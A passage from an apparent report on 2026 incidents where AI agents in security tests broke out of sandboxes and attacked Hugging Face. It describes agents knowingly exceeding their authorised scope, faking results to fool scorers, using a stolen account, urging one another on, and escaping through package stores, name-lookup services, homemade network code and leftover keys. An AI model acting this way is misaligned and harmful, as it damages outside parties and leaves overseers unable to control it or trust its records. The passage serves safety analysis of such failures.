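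The test itself also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some were probably impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that giving models the instructions and software it uses in its products could make them over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concludes that both companies' models seemed to be trying to finish their tests, not pursuing goals of their own.

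Most of the evidence against the models comes from their written reasoning. METR found that agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits, and found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

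Agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked results, though all the fakes it saw were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program and rarely showed signs of trying to fool people. This is somewhat reassuring, but overseers who rely on the same records could still be misled.

The speedrun case is also hard to blame on a setup mistake. A critic quoted in *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* says the model "hunted for the gap" in its sandbox. Its instructions conflicted, since the contest's instructions were to use GitHub, but OpenAI had told it to use only Slack and had blocked outside access. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The speedrun suggests such a statement may not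 be enough for a very persistent model.

Much of this dispute confuses whether the models knew they were crossing a limit with whether they wanted anything beyond their task. There is strong evidence that many of OpenAI's agents knew, and Opus 4.7 at least recognised that its target was real. There is little evidence that any of the models, except possibly ROME, had a further goal. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, which was broken into even if the aim was only to pass a test.

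The misconfigurations may also have helped produce the behaviour. OpenAI found that its research model probed its surroundings more and more over part of its training, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken. Some attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which encouraged more of them. By the time the model took ExploitGym, probing was a habit that repairing the test would not have removed.

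Of the three Anthropic models involved, only the newest stopped when it identified its target as real. That is encouraging, but Anthropic cautions that three unrelated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and says that even this model went further than it should have.

### Persuasion among the agents

None of these developers' accounts describes a model talking an overseer into opening its sandbox, as players do in the AI-box game. The closest thing was requests for access to restricted datasets on Hugging Face. The datasets' owners approved a few of these requests. One agent chose a stolen account for its request because the account looked established and seemed more likely to win approval. Anyone who approved such a request would have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI in a sandbox.

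While the agents were using a server they had hacked, another of them suggested sending a polite email to a dataset's owner and asked the rest for their consent. One vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that suggested it accepted the veto.

The agents were much more successful at persuading one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because the task did not authorise it. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission. Agents also recruited others to end their runs early, or to risk their chances of passing, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. METR followed 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% soon joined the attack. A few refused, including one that called it "clearly unethical".

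METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense alone. It suggests they could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Schroeder de Witt worried about this kind of shared knowledge. Most of the messages were in abbreviated English, so the agents were not hiding their meaning from people.

### Services left open for convenience

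OpenAI had provided the package store partly as a safety measure, to keep sandboxes from contacting public package sites directly. This left fewer connections to guard, but agents that took control of the store could use its connection to reach the internet.

In September, an OpenAI training run reached the internet through a name-lookup service, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Almost every program that uses a network needs this service, so it is easy to leave it available when closing other connections. But a lookup sends a name out and brings an answer back, so it is a two-way channel if the requests can reach outside servers.

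In another case, reported in November, an OpenAI research model wrote its own network code when its proxy failed. A proxy is a program that relays traffic, and developers can use one to control which outside services a model contacts. When a permitted route stops working, a persistent model may try to work around the failure, much as the research model did when its tools were missing.

Developers could close some of these openings by copying the necessary packages and addresses into the sandbox before a test and then disconnecting it. This would suit a short test with known requirements, but it would be inconvenient when training on thousands of varied tasks, where a missing package could make a task impossible. OpenAI's experience suggests that impossible tasks encourage agents to look for a way out.

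A shared service also lets information pass from one test to the next. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used it to regain administrator access. The clean machines that Babcock and colleagues recommended would not have been enough to prevent this, because the agents would still have shared the store.

### What the models knew about their overseers

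Mythos needed a way to reach the researcher, but it did not need any personal information about them. The message did not have to persuade anyone, because its arrival was enough to prove that the model had got out. Private facts about overseers also played no reported part in the other escapes. Those models got out by attacking software or using open connections, which they could do without understanding their overseers.

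Their beliefs about the tests mattered much more. OpenAI's agents learned about ExploitGym from its published paper and code, and many of them kept attacking Hugging Face because they were worried about a check that OpenAI had never installed. If they had known the check was missing, they could have submitted their calculated flags and stopped. They might also not have worried about it if they had known less about the test. In either case they would still have cheated, but with much less reason to attack another company.

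Claude's false beliefs came partly from its overseers. Mythos 5 had read that it had no internet access, so it looked for reasons to think that the real internet was a simulation, and took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof. Turchin had hoped that such doubts would restrain an AI, but they had the opposite effect on Claude, because the test rewarded breaking into computers and an attack on a simulated company would have hurt nobody.
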